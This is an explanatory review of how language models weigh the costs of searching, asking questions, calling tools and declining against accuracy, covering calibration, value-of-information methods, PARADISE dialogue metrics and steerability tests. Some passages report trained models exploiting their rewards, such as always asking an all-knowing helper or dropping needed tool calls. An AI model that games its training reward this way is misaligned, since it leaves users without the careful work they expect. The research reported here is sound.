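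Ding and colleagues also give a shortcut, picking a box once its probability exceeds γ, but it is exact only when two boxes remain. With the same three boxes and γ = 0.70, following the shortcut means checking, which has an expected reward of 0.672, lower than the 0.68 from picking immediately. They scored the model against the full calculation, which doesn't have this error.

Over 100 games, Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, played optimally 23% of the time without the probabilities and 94% with them. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the 0.649 of perfect play. No player could reliably find the best move without the probabilities, so the 23% isn't evidence of poor reasoning. In a published example, the model assumed that the boxes were equally likely, compared the options and sensibly picked one immediately.

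The model needed both the probabilities and reasoning to play well. With reasoning switched off, it played optimally in only 20% of games, even with the probabilities. In the example above, it checked the 4% box first and then the 68% box before picking the third, which by that point could earn at most 0.04.

### Questions from memory or from a search

The second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 questions from the PopQA dataset, mostly about obscure facts, and could search once per question. Ding and colleagues drew γ between 0.1 and 0.65 for each question, so a search removed between 35% and 90% of the reward. The prompt always included γ and the average accuracy after a search. The new method added to the prompt an estimate of the model's chance of answering that question from memory.

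To get this estimate, they asked the model how confident it was, then corrected the answer with isotonic regression. This method replaces each stated confidence with the model's accuracy on other questions where it was about that confident, without reversing the order of any two confidence levels. For example, if the model was right 30% of the time when it said 90%, 90% becomes 30%. The correction reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.618 to 0.029. The model answered only 22.6% of the questions correctly from memory, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 84%.

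| Method | Searches | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| With reasoning and estimates | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The estimates changed the reasoning model's behaviour more than its reward. Without them, the model mostly answered if it could produce a plausible answer and searched otherwise, largely regardless of γ. With them, it searched much more often when the penalty for searching was low and less often when it was high. But the reward rose by only 0.01, which could easily be chance with 1,000 questions.

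A rough calculation helps explain the small gain. A program that used only the two averages in the first rows of the table would search whenever γ was above 0.39 and score about 0.26. If the model could identify which questions it could answer from memory, and searched for all the others, it would score at least 0.36. The reasoning model already scored above 0.26 with its crude rule, and the estimates moved it only a little closer to 0.36.

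The improvement in calibration is less impressive than it looks, because calibration doesn't measure how well a model distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. A model that reported 22.6% confidence for every question would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would be useless for choosing which questions to search for. Isotonic regression corrects the confidence estimates but ranks the questions in almost the same order.

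### Testing a file before reading it

In the third experiment, an agent writes code to extract an answer from a data file whose format it doesn't know. It has to get three details right: the character that separates columns, the quotation mark, and whether to skip the first row. It can run a test that reveals one detail, or run its code and see what happens. Each test multiplies the reward by one discount factor, and each run of the code multiplies it by another. The filename gives hints, such as "tsv" for tab-separated values.

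The best policy depends on how much running the code reduces the reward compared with a test. Suppose the filename lets the agent guess each of three details correctly two-thirds of the time, so all three guesses are right about 30% of the time. Each test multiplies the reward by 0.9. If two code runs reduce the reward as much as one test, trying the code first and testing everything only if it fails has an expected reward of 0.74, against 0.69 for testing everything first. If one code run reduces the reward as much as four tests, testing everything first is better, with an expected reward of 0.48 against 0.42.

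Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,400 such tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning, then repeated the training with format probabilities in the prompt. A small separate model estimated these probabilities from the filename. The format it rated most likely was correct 67% of the time, which is about the best possible because the designers had chosen the formats partly at random.

Ordinary training raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the trained agent always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, whatever the relative cost. Training with the estimates gave a reward of 0.268, and the agent tried the code first more often when doing so had a low cost. Both agents answered over 99% of the tasks correctly, so nearly all of the difference in reward came from the cost of their tests and code runs.

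The gain was statistically significant only when running code cost half as much as a test or the same amount. When it cost two or four times as much, the results were indistinguishable, which makes sense because the ordinary agent tends to test first, and that suits expensive code. A fixed rule of trying the code first with the most likely format also did about as well as the trained agent at three of the four relative costs. An adaptive agent does reasonably well across all of them, so it is most useful to a developer who can't predict the costs.

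The estimates also have to be good. When Ding and colleagues scrambled some of them, reducing their accuracy to 52%, the reward fell to 0.251. Giving every format equal probability produced the same reward. This is below the 0.259 from training without estimates, which counts against the paper's claim that even noisy estimates help. Estimates that were usually wrong but 95% confident reduced the reward to 0.203.

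These experiments are good evidence that a model can be insensitive to costs because it lacks an estimate of how likely it is to be right. They are weaker evidence that supplying the estimate increases reward by much. A large change in behaviour adds little reward when the options in many of the changed decisions were almost equally good, or when behaving the same way regardless of cost already works well for most of the costs.

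### Charging for searches

Penalizing searches can also teach a model to recognize what it knows, without anyone measuring its knowledge first. In *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions with up to five searches. Its reward was correctness multiplied by a search penalty. The penalty depended on the fewest searches used by any correct rollout in the group, so the group served as a test of the model's knowledge. If no rollout answered correctly from memory but one was correct after a single search, a single search carried no penalty. If some rollout did answer correctly from memory, a correct answer after one search lost about 10% of its reward under a mild penalty and all of it under a strict one.

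On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the model with the mild penalty searched once for almost every question. It would have done better to skip the search when it reliably knew the answer, because searching then adds a penalty without improving accuracy. With the strict penalty, the model answered 36% of the questions from memory, and overall accuracy fell from 59.8% to 56.4%. Its answers from memory were right 57% of the time, about as often as its answers after a search, so it had learned fairly well which questions it could answer without searching.

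Gul and colleagues then took away the search tool and treated any attempt to search as a refusal to answer. The search-trained model declined 85% of the questions that the original model always got wrong and 19% of those the original model always got right. A model trained specifically to decline, using labels for which questions it could answer, declined 85% and 13% of the same two groups. The search-trained model did nearly as well without such labels, and it can still look up the answer when it has the tool.

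However, the decision to search depends on the cost of a search and the quality of the results, while the decision to decline should depend on how harmful a wrong answer would be. This reward scores a wrong answer no lower than no answer. A model that declines trivia questions at the right rate may therefore answer medical questions far too readily.

The training is also delicate. Unless the model first imitated examples with random numbers of searches, the strict penalty led it to stop searching altogether on two of the three datasets. When Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always returned the correct answer, the model soon asked for help on every question in every run, even under the strict penalty. Always asking is an easy strategy to discover, and it earns a good reward before the model has learned which answers it could give from memory. An assistant that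 trains with an unrealistically helpful simulated user could also learn to always ask.

### Confidence that a model states but doesn't use

Instead of training a model, a developer could state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt and ask for the model's confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this on ten models, mostly from 2025. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one scored −λ, and declining scored 0. With confidence c, answering has an expected score of c − λ(1 − c), so a model should answer when

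c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% at λ = 1, 91% at λ = 10 and 99% at λ = 100. But the models kept answering almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

When a program applied the formula to each model's stated confidence, scores at high penalties improved considerably, so the models had been failing to act on their own confidence. GPT-5 mini's average, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten models still scored below 0, the score for declining every question. Their confidence was also far too high, with calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85.

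*I-CALM* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini responds to some stated rewards but not others. On PopQA, with 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, 42% of its answers were wrong. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 left that share about the same. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 reduced it to 29%. The model still answered some questions, although declining earned 40 times as much as a correct answer.

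### Estimating the value of a question as it arises

Another option is to have a program combine the cost with the model's estimates, so that the model doesn't have to. Dong and colleagues do this in *Value of Information*, with no additional training. They ask the model for the probability of each thing the user might want. The value of acting now, V, is the expected utility of the best action under those probabilities. For each candidate question, the model then predicts the possible replies and updates its probabilities after each. The value of the question is

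VoI = (average of V after each reply, weighted by its probability) − V now

The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost c, and otherwise acts. This is the same comparison as α < δ, with a new estimate of δ for each question.

The method also accounts for the stakes. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, naming the right animal in a guessing game is worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10. If a question carries a penalty of 0.05 and raises the chance of success by three percentage points, it adds 0.03 to the expected reward in the game and 0.3 in the diagnosis, so it is worth asking only in the diagnosis. An agent that asks until it reaches a fixed level of confidence would treat the two tasks alike.

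Across four kinds of task, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition. The results at different costs are more mixed. In a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash that combined the animal game and the diagnoses, the method scored 5.01 at a cost of 0.05, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At a cost of 0.10, it scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would have stopped asking at that cost. A plausible cause is that the method overestimated the value of questions, since the model's probabilities were less reliable for medical diagnoses, where a correct answer is worth the most.

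Looking only one question ahead can cause the opposite mistake. With 100 equally likely animals, the best first yes-or-no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%. If each question costs 0.05, that gain of 0.01 is too small to justify asking, so the agent would guess immediately. But seven questions could identify the animal for a total cost of 0.35, leaving a net value of 0.65. The method can therefore miss questions that are valuable only as part of a series. Its cost formula also leaves out the many extra model calls needed to simulate replies.

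### Tool calls that are not worth making

Free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected score, because the reasoner can ignore it. Current agents are less careful about how they use information. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions about images and can call tools to read text, detect objects or crop the picture. They recorded the agent's preferred answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. A call changed a wrong answer to a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer to a wrong one 9.9% of the time. The other 78.3% did neither, though some of those calls may have helped later.

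Part of the problem is that agents rely too heavily on what their tools report. In a controlled test with objects that were in the picture, the model's probability that the object was visible was 99% after a correct detector report, but 14% after a false report that the detector had found nothing. Telling the model to be sceptical raised the 14% only to 46%.

Liu, Song and colleagues trained a simple classifier to decide whether each proposed tool call should go ahead. The classifier is given the proposed call and a text record of the task so far, but not the image or the model's internal state. On a 30-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on other datasets reduced calls from 2.73 to about 1 per question and token use by 36%, while accuracy changed from 70.8% to 71.2%. Much of the waste followed a simple pattern, since a version that was given only the name of the proposed tool saved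 25% of the tokens. However, that version had the advantage of being trained on the same kinds of tasks it was tested on.

Asking the agent to judge whether each call was worthwhile raised calls to 5.88 per question and lowered accuracy to 60.0%. *BAGEN* (2026) reports that five frontier models were too optimistic about how much more budget they would need, and slow to detect that they were going to fail.

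*CARE-PO* instead puts an outside estimate into the training reward. Before training, another model estimates how many calls each task needs and what evidence they should find. The penalty per call is smaller on tasks that need more calls. The reward also penalizes missing evidence, so a lucky answer with no calls is penalized as much as one that uses the full estimated number of calls. This matters because a 27-billion-parameter model trained with a more conventional efficiency reward drifted towards making no calls.

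The researchers tested the low and high effort settings at three model sizes on GAIA, a set of long tasks that require several tools. Five of the six combinations succeeded more often than the original models and made fewer calls, and the sixth matched the original's success rate with 59% fewer calls. On four other sets of questions, the largest and smallest models kept or improved their success rates with fewer calls. The 9-billion-parameter model became less accurate at both settings, so it had learned to skip some calls that it still needed.

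## Does one weighted sum describe what users want?

A model can estimate its chances of being right perfectly, apply every stated penalty correctly, and still serve someone badly if the formula misdescribes what that person wants. Subtracting α per question and β per word assumes that every question is equally annoying and that a point of accuracy always has the same value. That may be close enough on average over many ordinary conversations, but it is inaccurate for people with deadlines, limited patience or a lot at stake. Researchers first tested such formulas on telephone systems in the 1990s.

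### Fitting the weights to satisfaction

Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed a way to score spoken dialogue systems, such as a telephone service that gives train times. They had in mind a comparison of two such services. One confirmed every detail explicitly and succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers who compared them couldn't tell whether success or brevity mattered more. PARADISE puts both into one formula:

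Performance = a × N(κ) − w₁ × N(c₁) − w₂ × N(c₂) − …

Here κ measures task success as the share of details, such as the departure city, that the system and the caller got right. It is adjusted so that chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Each c is an interaction cost, such as the total number of utterances or the number used to repair misunderstandings. N converts each measure into standard deviations above or below its average, which puts seconds and utterances on a common scale.

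Users hold conversations with the system and rate their satisfaction in a survey. Linear regression then finds the weights (a, w₁, w₂ and so on) that best predict these ratings.

Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data on 16 callers. The regression gave a weight of 0.40 to task success and 0.78 to repair utterances. In the original units rather than standard deviations, one repair utterance lowers predicted satisfaction about as much as losing 5.5 points of task success on a scale of 100. The less successful service scored higher because it needed far fewer repairs. The formula explained 92% of the variance in satisfaction ratings between callers, but that figure comes from the invented data.

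In Walker's *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, 73 people each made three calls to ELVIS, a system that read out email over the telephone. A weighted sum fitted to predict their satisfaction explained only 39% of the variance, and about as much on calls left out of the fitting. How well ELVIS understood the caller had the largest weight, 0.54, which was twice the weight on whether the caller thought the task was complete. The sum included neither the length of the call nor the number of turns.

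The formula also gives a positive weight, 0.15, to the share of utterances in which ELVIS said that it hadn't understood. This makes no sense as a measure of what callers want, since nobody wants to hear that more often. Perhaps, at a given level of understanding, callers mind an admitted failure less than a wrong guess. Regression weights describe how measures vary together across calls, so it is risky to copy them into a reward as if they showed how much callers value each measure.

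Walker used the formula as a reward, and it seems to have worked. ELVIS learned to lead the conversation instead of letting the caller lead. Six new users then gave an average satisfaction rating of 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 27.5 in the training calls. Their calls were also 18% longer.

Later developers of dialogue systems often skipped the fitting and subtracted a fixed amount per turn. A common choice was 20 points for success minus 1 point per turn, so each extra turn cancelled out a gain of five percentage points in the success rate. The new ELVIS raised the success rate from 85% to 94%, but its calls took six more turns, so its score would have fallen from −6.1 to −10.4. The six users were more satisfied with the new version's calls despite the lower score, though six people are too few to settle much.

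The weights were also unstable. Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, applied the method to two versions of a spoken weather service, with 76 and 68 users. A hidden person did the speech understanding in both versions and also chose the replies in the first, while a program chose them in the second. Removing outliers raised the share of variance in satisfaction that the formula explained from 44% to 58% for the first version and from 18% to 26% for the second. The two versions' formulas had no predictor in common. The main predictor in the first was how often the service had no data to give. The predictors in the second were task success, the time taken, and how much of the conversation was spent checking information.

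Hajdinjak and Mihelič also question the target, which in PARADISE studies is usually the sum of the answers to about eight survey questions. Different answers can have different causes. In the second version of the weather service, the best predictor of how easy people found the task was not the best predictor of how sluggish they found the system, so a sum of the two answers has no obvious meaning.

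Separate weights are difficult to estimate when costs rise and fall together. In the invented train data, the number of utterances and the number of repairs had a correlation of 0.91, so the regression dropped utterances as redundant. It would be a mistake to conclude that callers don't mind long conversations. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), which draws on 90 usability tests, reports correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 between standard measures of the same task. With satisfaction ratings of the whole test instead of each task, the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.24. The weights a developer estimates could therefore depend heavily on whether users rate their satisfaction after each task or after the whole test.

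Because ratings are noisy and callers differ, a weighted sum could describe each caller perfectly and still fit badly when everyone shares one set of weights. The weather service results are more worrying, because they suggest that even average weights need refitting whenever the system changes. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that researchers were using PARADISE much less by then, because more sophisticated chatbots were too complex for it to assess well.

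### Why add costs up at all

The weighted sum remains in use because it is convenient. It describes a user with two numbers, which one model can take as input, as conditional language policies do. The two numbers also put questions and words on the same scale. At α = 20 and β = 0.5, a question is as bad as 40 words, so an assistant that could avoid a question by writing 30 more words should write them.

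There is a better argument too, which is that a price can do the work of a budget. Suppose an assistant has four prompts, on which a clarification question would add 50, 30, 15 and 5 points of accuracy, and it may ask two questions in total. It should obviously ask on the first two. To get the same result from a price, replace the limit with a penalty for exceeding it and maximise

total accuracy − α × (questions − 2)

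The 2 adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on accuracy minus α for each question asked. Any α between 15 and 30 makes the assistant ask on only the first two prompts. In constrained optimisation α is called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and it measures how much accuracy would rise if the limit were relaxed. Here a third question would add 15 points.

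So someone who can't say how many points a question is worth may still be able to say how many questions per day are tolerable, and a developer can search for the α that produces that number. This controls the total or average over many prompts but doesn't guarantee a limit in any single conversation.

### A setting that no weight selects

Suppose a model can answer a question at three levels of effort, and the user minds only the waiting time. The score is accuracy minus λ times the wait in seconds.

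| Setting | Seconds | Accuracy | Score at λ = 0.4 | Score at λ = 0.75 | Score at λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 60 | 56 | 52.5 | 49 |
| Medium | 30 | 70 | 58 | 47.5 | 37 |
| Long | 50 | 90 | 70 | 52.5 | 35 |

Medium is a reasonable option because it is more accurate than Quick and faster than Long, which puts it on the Pareto frontier of these three settings. But no value of λ gives it the highest score. It beats Quick only when 70 − 30λ > 60 − 10λ, which requires λ below 0.5, and it beats Long only when 70 − 30λ > 90 − 50λ, which requires λ above 1.

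On a graph of accuracy against time, the straight line from Quick to Long passes through 75% at 30 seconds, and Medium lies below it at 70%. A weighted sum can never select a point below such a line. Options with the same score lie on a straight line with slope λ, and as that line moves down from above, it always touches Quick or Long before Medium.

The usual reply is that the user loses nothing. If the model chooses between Quick and Long by coin toss, the wait averages 30 seconds and accuracy averages 75%, which is five points better than Medium for the same average wait. Mixing Quick and Long in some proportion beats any point below the line between them, so a user who cares only about averages should never want such a point.

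In practice a model can do better than toss a coin, because prompts differ. On an easy prompt, extra time adds little, so Quick becomes the better choice at a lower λ, while on a hard one Long may remain better at a much higher λ. With a single λ, the model therefore uses Quick for easy prompts and Long for hard ones, and average waiting time changes gradually as λ changes. On any one kind of prompt, though, the waiting time changes abruptly. With the numbers in the table, the model should take 50 seconds at λ = 0.74 and 10 seconds at λ = 0.76.

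Suppose someone on the phone to a customer needs an answer within 30 seconds, and a later one is useless. Quick is right 60% of the time and Medium 70%. The coin toss still takes 30 seconds on average, but half its answers are late, so it gives a correct answer in time on only 30% of calls. An early answer on one call doesn't make up for a late one on the next. Medium is the best setting for this person, but no penalty per second gives it the highest weighted sum.

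The weighted sum fails here because it gives every second the same weight. This user doesn't mind waiting up to 30 seconds, but any longer makes the answer useless. A hard limit describes this preference much better. Medium is the most accurate setting that takes at most 30 seconds.

### Costs that change along the way

Deadlines are an extreme case of a cost that isn't constant per unit. Milder cases are common, and clarification questions are probably the most important.

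Suppose the first question bothers a user by 10 points and the second by 30, and each would add 20 points of accuracy. The assistant should ask once and stop, for a net gain of 10. With a constant penalty α per question, it would instead ask both if α is below 20 and neither if α is above 20. A developer can fix this by giving each successive question its own penalty, since the assistant can count how many it has already asked. The formula is still a sum, but users have to supply more numbers.

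The price doesn't always rise, either. Someone who has already stopped work to answer one question may not mind a second in the same message. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, defined 20 preferences for simulated users of a coding and research agent, and several of them depend on how and when the agent asks:

| The user wants | Loss in training reward |
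|---|---|
| No questions | 1 point if the agent asks anything |
| At least three questions | 1 point for each turn of questions short of three |
| Questions only at the start | 1 point if the agent asks any later |
| All questions together | 1 point if the agent asks in more than one turn |

A high α would handle the first of these well enough. The second needs a reward for asking questions that stops after three turns of them, and the last two depend on timing, which α does not account for. Other simulated users answer only multiple-choice questions, or want the agent to try the task before it asks anything. Sun and colleagues made these preferences up, and some are not very plausible, such as wanting a joke in every question. They still show that a penalty per question can easily fail to capture an ordinary request.

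The effort each word takes can also change within an answer. Berant and colleagues' method can adjust β to the device but can't vary it within one answer. On a phone, the words that fit on the first screen take little effort, and those after it require scrolling. A listener can't skip ahead to the relevant year in a spoken list, so every item before it adds to the wait.

Accuracy is worth more when the stakes are higher, and Dong and colleagues' method allows for this by specifying the stakes of each task separately from the penalty for asking a question. With a single α, the user would have to make the adjustment. If a mistake is ten times as bad, each accuracy point is worth ten times as much, which is equivalent to dividing α by ten. A user who sets α once, with trivia in mind, will get the wrong behaviour on high-stakes tasks.

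A percentage point of accuracy can also be worth more when accuracy is already high. If an assistant improves from 50% to 60%, its user still has to check every answer, but an improvement from 89% to 99% may let the user stop checking, which saves far more time.

Finally, costs can interact. A weighted sum assumes that how much people mind a long conversation doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. But ten minutes of questions followed by a wrong answer is probably worse than the two counted separately. Walker and colleagues explicitly assumed that success and the various costs were independent, because they seemed to be. They allowed that later data might show otherwise, in which case the formula would need extra terms for combinations.

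### Working out the weights from choices

If people can't name their weights, their choices may reveal them. Someone who accepts a question that gains 30 points of accuracy must have an α below 30. If the same person refuses a question that gains 10, α must be above 10. Offering a question that gains 20 would then narrow α to between 10 and 20 if they accept, or between 20 and 30 if they refuse. Each further choice halves the range, so five more would narrow it to less than a point.

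Real people are less consistent than that, so a statistical model would let the chance of accepting rise smoothly with the gain δ:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ − α) / s))

The person accepts half the time when δ = α, and s measures how erratic their choices are. If someone accepts 90% of the questions that gain 30 points and 10% of those that gain 10, then α is 20 and s is about 4.6.

Choices between different kinds of reply also give information about β. In the Harry Potter example, if a user prefers the 15-word list to a question, then 14β < α. If α is below 30, β must be below about 2.1 points per word.

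But users of a real assistant never see δ. They see a question and either answer it or don't, and those who ignore it may find it annoying or pointless, or may have left. The assistant would have to estimate the gain itself, and an overconfident assistant underestimates how much a question would help. It would then see people answering questions that seem to gain only 5 points and conclude that they hardly mind being asked.

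Pooling people's choices also hides differences between them. If half of all users have an α of 5 and the other half 45, the average is 25. An assistant trained with α = 25 won't ask a question that would gain 20 points. This suits the second group, but each member of the first group loses a net 15 points whenever the assistant doesn't ask such a question. Berant and colleagues avoid these difficulties by taking α and β as given.

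*Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) goes further and learns from each user's reactions. It starts from the fixed penalties described earlier, such as 0.12 for asking the user, and predicts the feedback that an action will get as

default score + personal adjustment − λ × stated cost

Only the personal adjustment changes with experience. After each interaction, the method receives the user's reaction as a single number between −1 and 1 and updates a probability distribution over this user's preferences. To choose the next action, it draws one set of preferences from that distribution and takes the action that would be best under them. It therefore sometimes tries actions whose value to the user is uncertain, which it needs to do to learn.

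The stated cost is therefore only a starting point. With λ at 1, a user whose adjustment for questions is +0.20 has an effective cost of −0.08 and would rather be asked. The adjustment can also depend on the situation, so the method could learn that someone dislikes questions in general but welcomes them when the task is risky. This accounts for some of the varying costs above, although a single reaction to a whole interaction doesn't show whether the question or the answer caused it.

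In tests on four kinds of customer-service task, the method raised personalised reward by 0.077 and agreement with the user's preferences by 0.281, compared with the same agent without it. The results were too uncertain to show whether it helped or hurt task success. The preferences about length were synthetic, so the tests show that the method can recover preferences that fit its formula, but not that people's actual preferences fit it.

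### Evidence from people

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to work with people over several turns, and then tested it on real users. To score a reply, they let a simulated user continue the conversation for up to two more turns, and calculated

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The penalty applies to tokens that the user reads or writes, and another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. The formula is a weighted sum except that the token penalty is capped. With λ at 0.0005 for code and mathematics, a conversation reaches the cap at 2,000 tokens, and further text adds no penalty. For documents, Wu and colleagues reduced λ to 0.0001 because long documents would otherwise reach the cap too easily. They chose that weight to make training work, so it is weak evidence of how much readers mind long text.

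A 50-token clarifying question lowers the weighted sum by 0.005 when λ is 0.0001. But the judge's instructions in the experiments reserve the top interactivity score for an assistant that asks all relevant questions, so asking can raise the sum by much more than that. On reading-comprehension questions that it hadn't trained on, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

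In the user study, 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model with instructions to be proactive, or CollabLLM. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. They rated the interaction every three turns and the document at the end, on a scale from 1 to 10.

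Users rated CollabLLM's documents 8.50 on average, and 56.9% gave theirs a 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% for the original model. The paper's headline 17.6% rise in satisfaction appears to be the difference between those two percentages. The advantage in average scores looks much smaller. Microsoft's *CollabLLM* article reports a lead of 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction over the better of the other two assistants. CollabLLM's users also finished 129 seconds (10.4%) sooner than the original model's users and 15.6% sooner than the proactive model's.

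Users of the proactive model took the longest, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A fixed penalty per question would have counted a repeated question the same as a new one, but this user clearly minded the repeats more. Ratings of the proactive model still rose as the conversation went on, while those of the original model, which asked less, declined between the sixth and ninth turns. People seem willing to answer questions for quite a while if the questions lead to progress.

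The time saving should be treated with some caution because everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so impatient users could not leave early. The study also provides almost no evidence about how users weigh quality against time. CollabLLM's users were both happier and faster, so any positive weights on the two would favour it. Measuring the trade-off would require users to choose between an assistant that does better work and one that is easier to deal with.

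Sun and colleagues' study comes closer to such a choice. Their reward penalizes each question according to the effort of answering it. The penalty is zero if the user already has the answer in mind, 0.1 if the user has to reply "I don't know", and 0.5 if the user would have to look something up, for example by reading code. The agent gets a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are easy. The total reward is the sum of these terms, a task score, and the penalties for violating the user's preferences.

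Sun and colleagues set these weights by trial and error, adjusting them until the agent behaved as they thought it should, whereas PARADISE works out the weights from people's ratings. With no penalties or bonuses, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, about half of them good. With penalties alone, it asked 0.81 questions per task, 90% of them good. Adding the bonus raised the number to 1.10, with 93% good.

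On the task of finding which functions in a program need changing, training the model to ask easier questions lowered its score very little. A 36-billion-parameter model trained only on task success scored 56.8, and 42% of its sessions were low-effort for the simulated user. With the full reward, it scored 56.3, and 76% of its sessions were low-effort. Any user who minds difficult questions even slightly should prefer the second agent, so a rough guess at the weights was good enough here.

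Then 33 people with programming experience worked through software problems with this agent, with the untrained model it came from, and with GPT-5, for 300 sessions in all. GPT-5 resolved 85% of the problems, compared with 71% for the trained agent and 70% for the untrained model. But the trained agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with about 35% for the others, and participants judged its number of questions about right 79% of the time. Many thought the other two asked too few. Overall satisfaction was almost equal for GPT-5 (3.79) and the trained agent (3.75), and lower for the untrained model (3.45).

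Taken at face value, these results imply that better communication made up for a success rate 14 percentage points lower, and that the penalty for a question was negative for many of these users, meaning they preferred to be asked. But participants could see a full description of the problem and the correct fix while they talked to the agent. This made questions much easier to answer than they would be for someone with a real bug, and participants had no broken software to deal with if the repair failed. A programmer whose own software stayed broken might have given GPT-5 a much bigger lead.

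The study also casts doubt on the effort penalties. During training, the simulated users recorded almost no high-effort questions, but human participants reported more of them from the trained agent than from either of the other agents. Some complained that it asked too much or kept asking for details they couldn't provide. The agent had learned to avoid questions that simulated users find difficult, but people found different questions difficult.

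## Does a trained model respond correctly to costs it never saw?

Training covers only a few of the costs that users might state. Berant and colleagues trained their assistant with a cost per question, α, of 0, 2 or 20 and a cost per word, β, of 0.1, 0.7 or 5. A user may set α to 10 or 60, or an application may use the assistant for legal questions instead of trivia. The assistant may have learned to compare the cost of a question with its likely gain, which works for any value of α, or it may have learned only how often to ask at each of the three values used in training.

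### Four ways for a cost to be new

*Interpolation* means using the model at cost values between those in training, such as α = 10. *Extrapolation* means using it at values beyond them, such as α = 60. A cost can also be new because it is combined with another cost in a new way, or because the subject or task is new. A model can respond correctly in any one of these cases and fail in the others.

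The Harry Potter question shows how a model can respond correctly to costs between those it was trained on and still fail at higher ones. With two equally likely readings, asking gains 50 points. When words are heavily penalized (β = 5), asking is therefore the best reply at α = 0, 2 and 20, and at every value in between. A model that has only learned to ask on questions like this one makes no mistakes until α passes 50, when it should start guessing. Other prompts, on which asking gains less, may teach the model the general rule, but it may still not apply that rule here.

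A model can respond wrongly to a new combination of costs even if it saw each value in training. Suppose that training includes α = 20 with β = 0.7, where the 15-word list is best, and α = 2 with β = 5, where asking is best. A model can get both right by using only β, listing the answers when β is low and asking when it is high. At the new combination of α = 2 and β = 0.7, it would then list the answers for a reward of 89.5, although asking would earn 97.3.

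A new subject changes the gain from asking a question rather than the cost. A model that has learned how much a question helps with trivia may misestimate how much one helps with a contract, and then choose the wrong action even if it compares cost and gain correctly.

### Right on average, wrong on many prompts

Berant and colleagues measure steerability in two ways. The first, *corpus-level steerability*, is whether average behaviour over many prompts moves in the right direction when a cost changes. Their trained 9-billion-parameter model does well on this. On AmbigQA, the general-knowledge questions, it asks in 55% of conversations at α = 0, 43% at α = 2 and 18% at α = 20. It lists answers in 29% of conversations at β = 0.1 and 9% at β = 5. Smaller models also move in the right direction on PACIFIC, the questions about financial reports. Gemma 2 2B goes from asking 35% of the time to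 12%, and Qwen 3 4B from 6.3% to 2.5%. This measure can be easy to pass, since a model that hardly ever asks, like Qwen, only has to ask slightly less.

*Prompt-level steerability* is whether the model changes its action on the particular prompts where the change is optimal. The calculation for a rise in α from 0 to 20 goes as follows:

1. For each prompt, the program samples 64 conversations for each course of action at each cost, and treats the course with the highest average reward as optimal.
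2. It labels the prompt according to whether the optimal course drops a question, adds one, or stays the same in this respect when α rises.
3. It samples 256 conversations from the model at each cost, takes the most frequent course of action as the model's choice, and labels the change in the same way.
4. *Recall* is the share of the prompts needing a change on which the model makes the right one. *Precision* is the share of the model's changes that are right. F1 is again their harmonic mean, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

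The program repeats this at each value of β and averages the results. For the word cost, it raises β from 0.1 to 5 and checks whether the reply changes to or from a list.

Here is an invented example with ten prompts:

| Prompts | Gain from asking | Best at α = 0 | Best at α = 20 | Model at α = 0 | Model at α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | Ask | Guess | Ask | Ask |
| 4 | 10 | Ask | Guess | Ask | Guess |
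| 5 | 50 | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| 6, 7, 8 | 50 | Ask | Ask | Ask | Guess |
| 9, 10 | −5 | Guess | Guess | Guess | Guess |

The best policy and the model both ask on 80% of the prompts at α = 0 and 40% at α = 20, so the model's corpus-level behaviour is perfect. But at α = 20 the best policy stops asking on prompts 1 to 4, while the model stops asking on prompts 4, 6, 7 and 8. Only prompt 4 is in both sets of four, so recall, precision and F1 are all 0.25.

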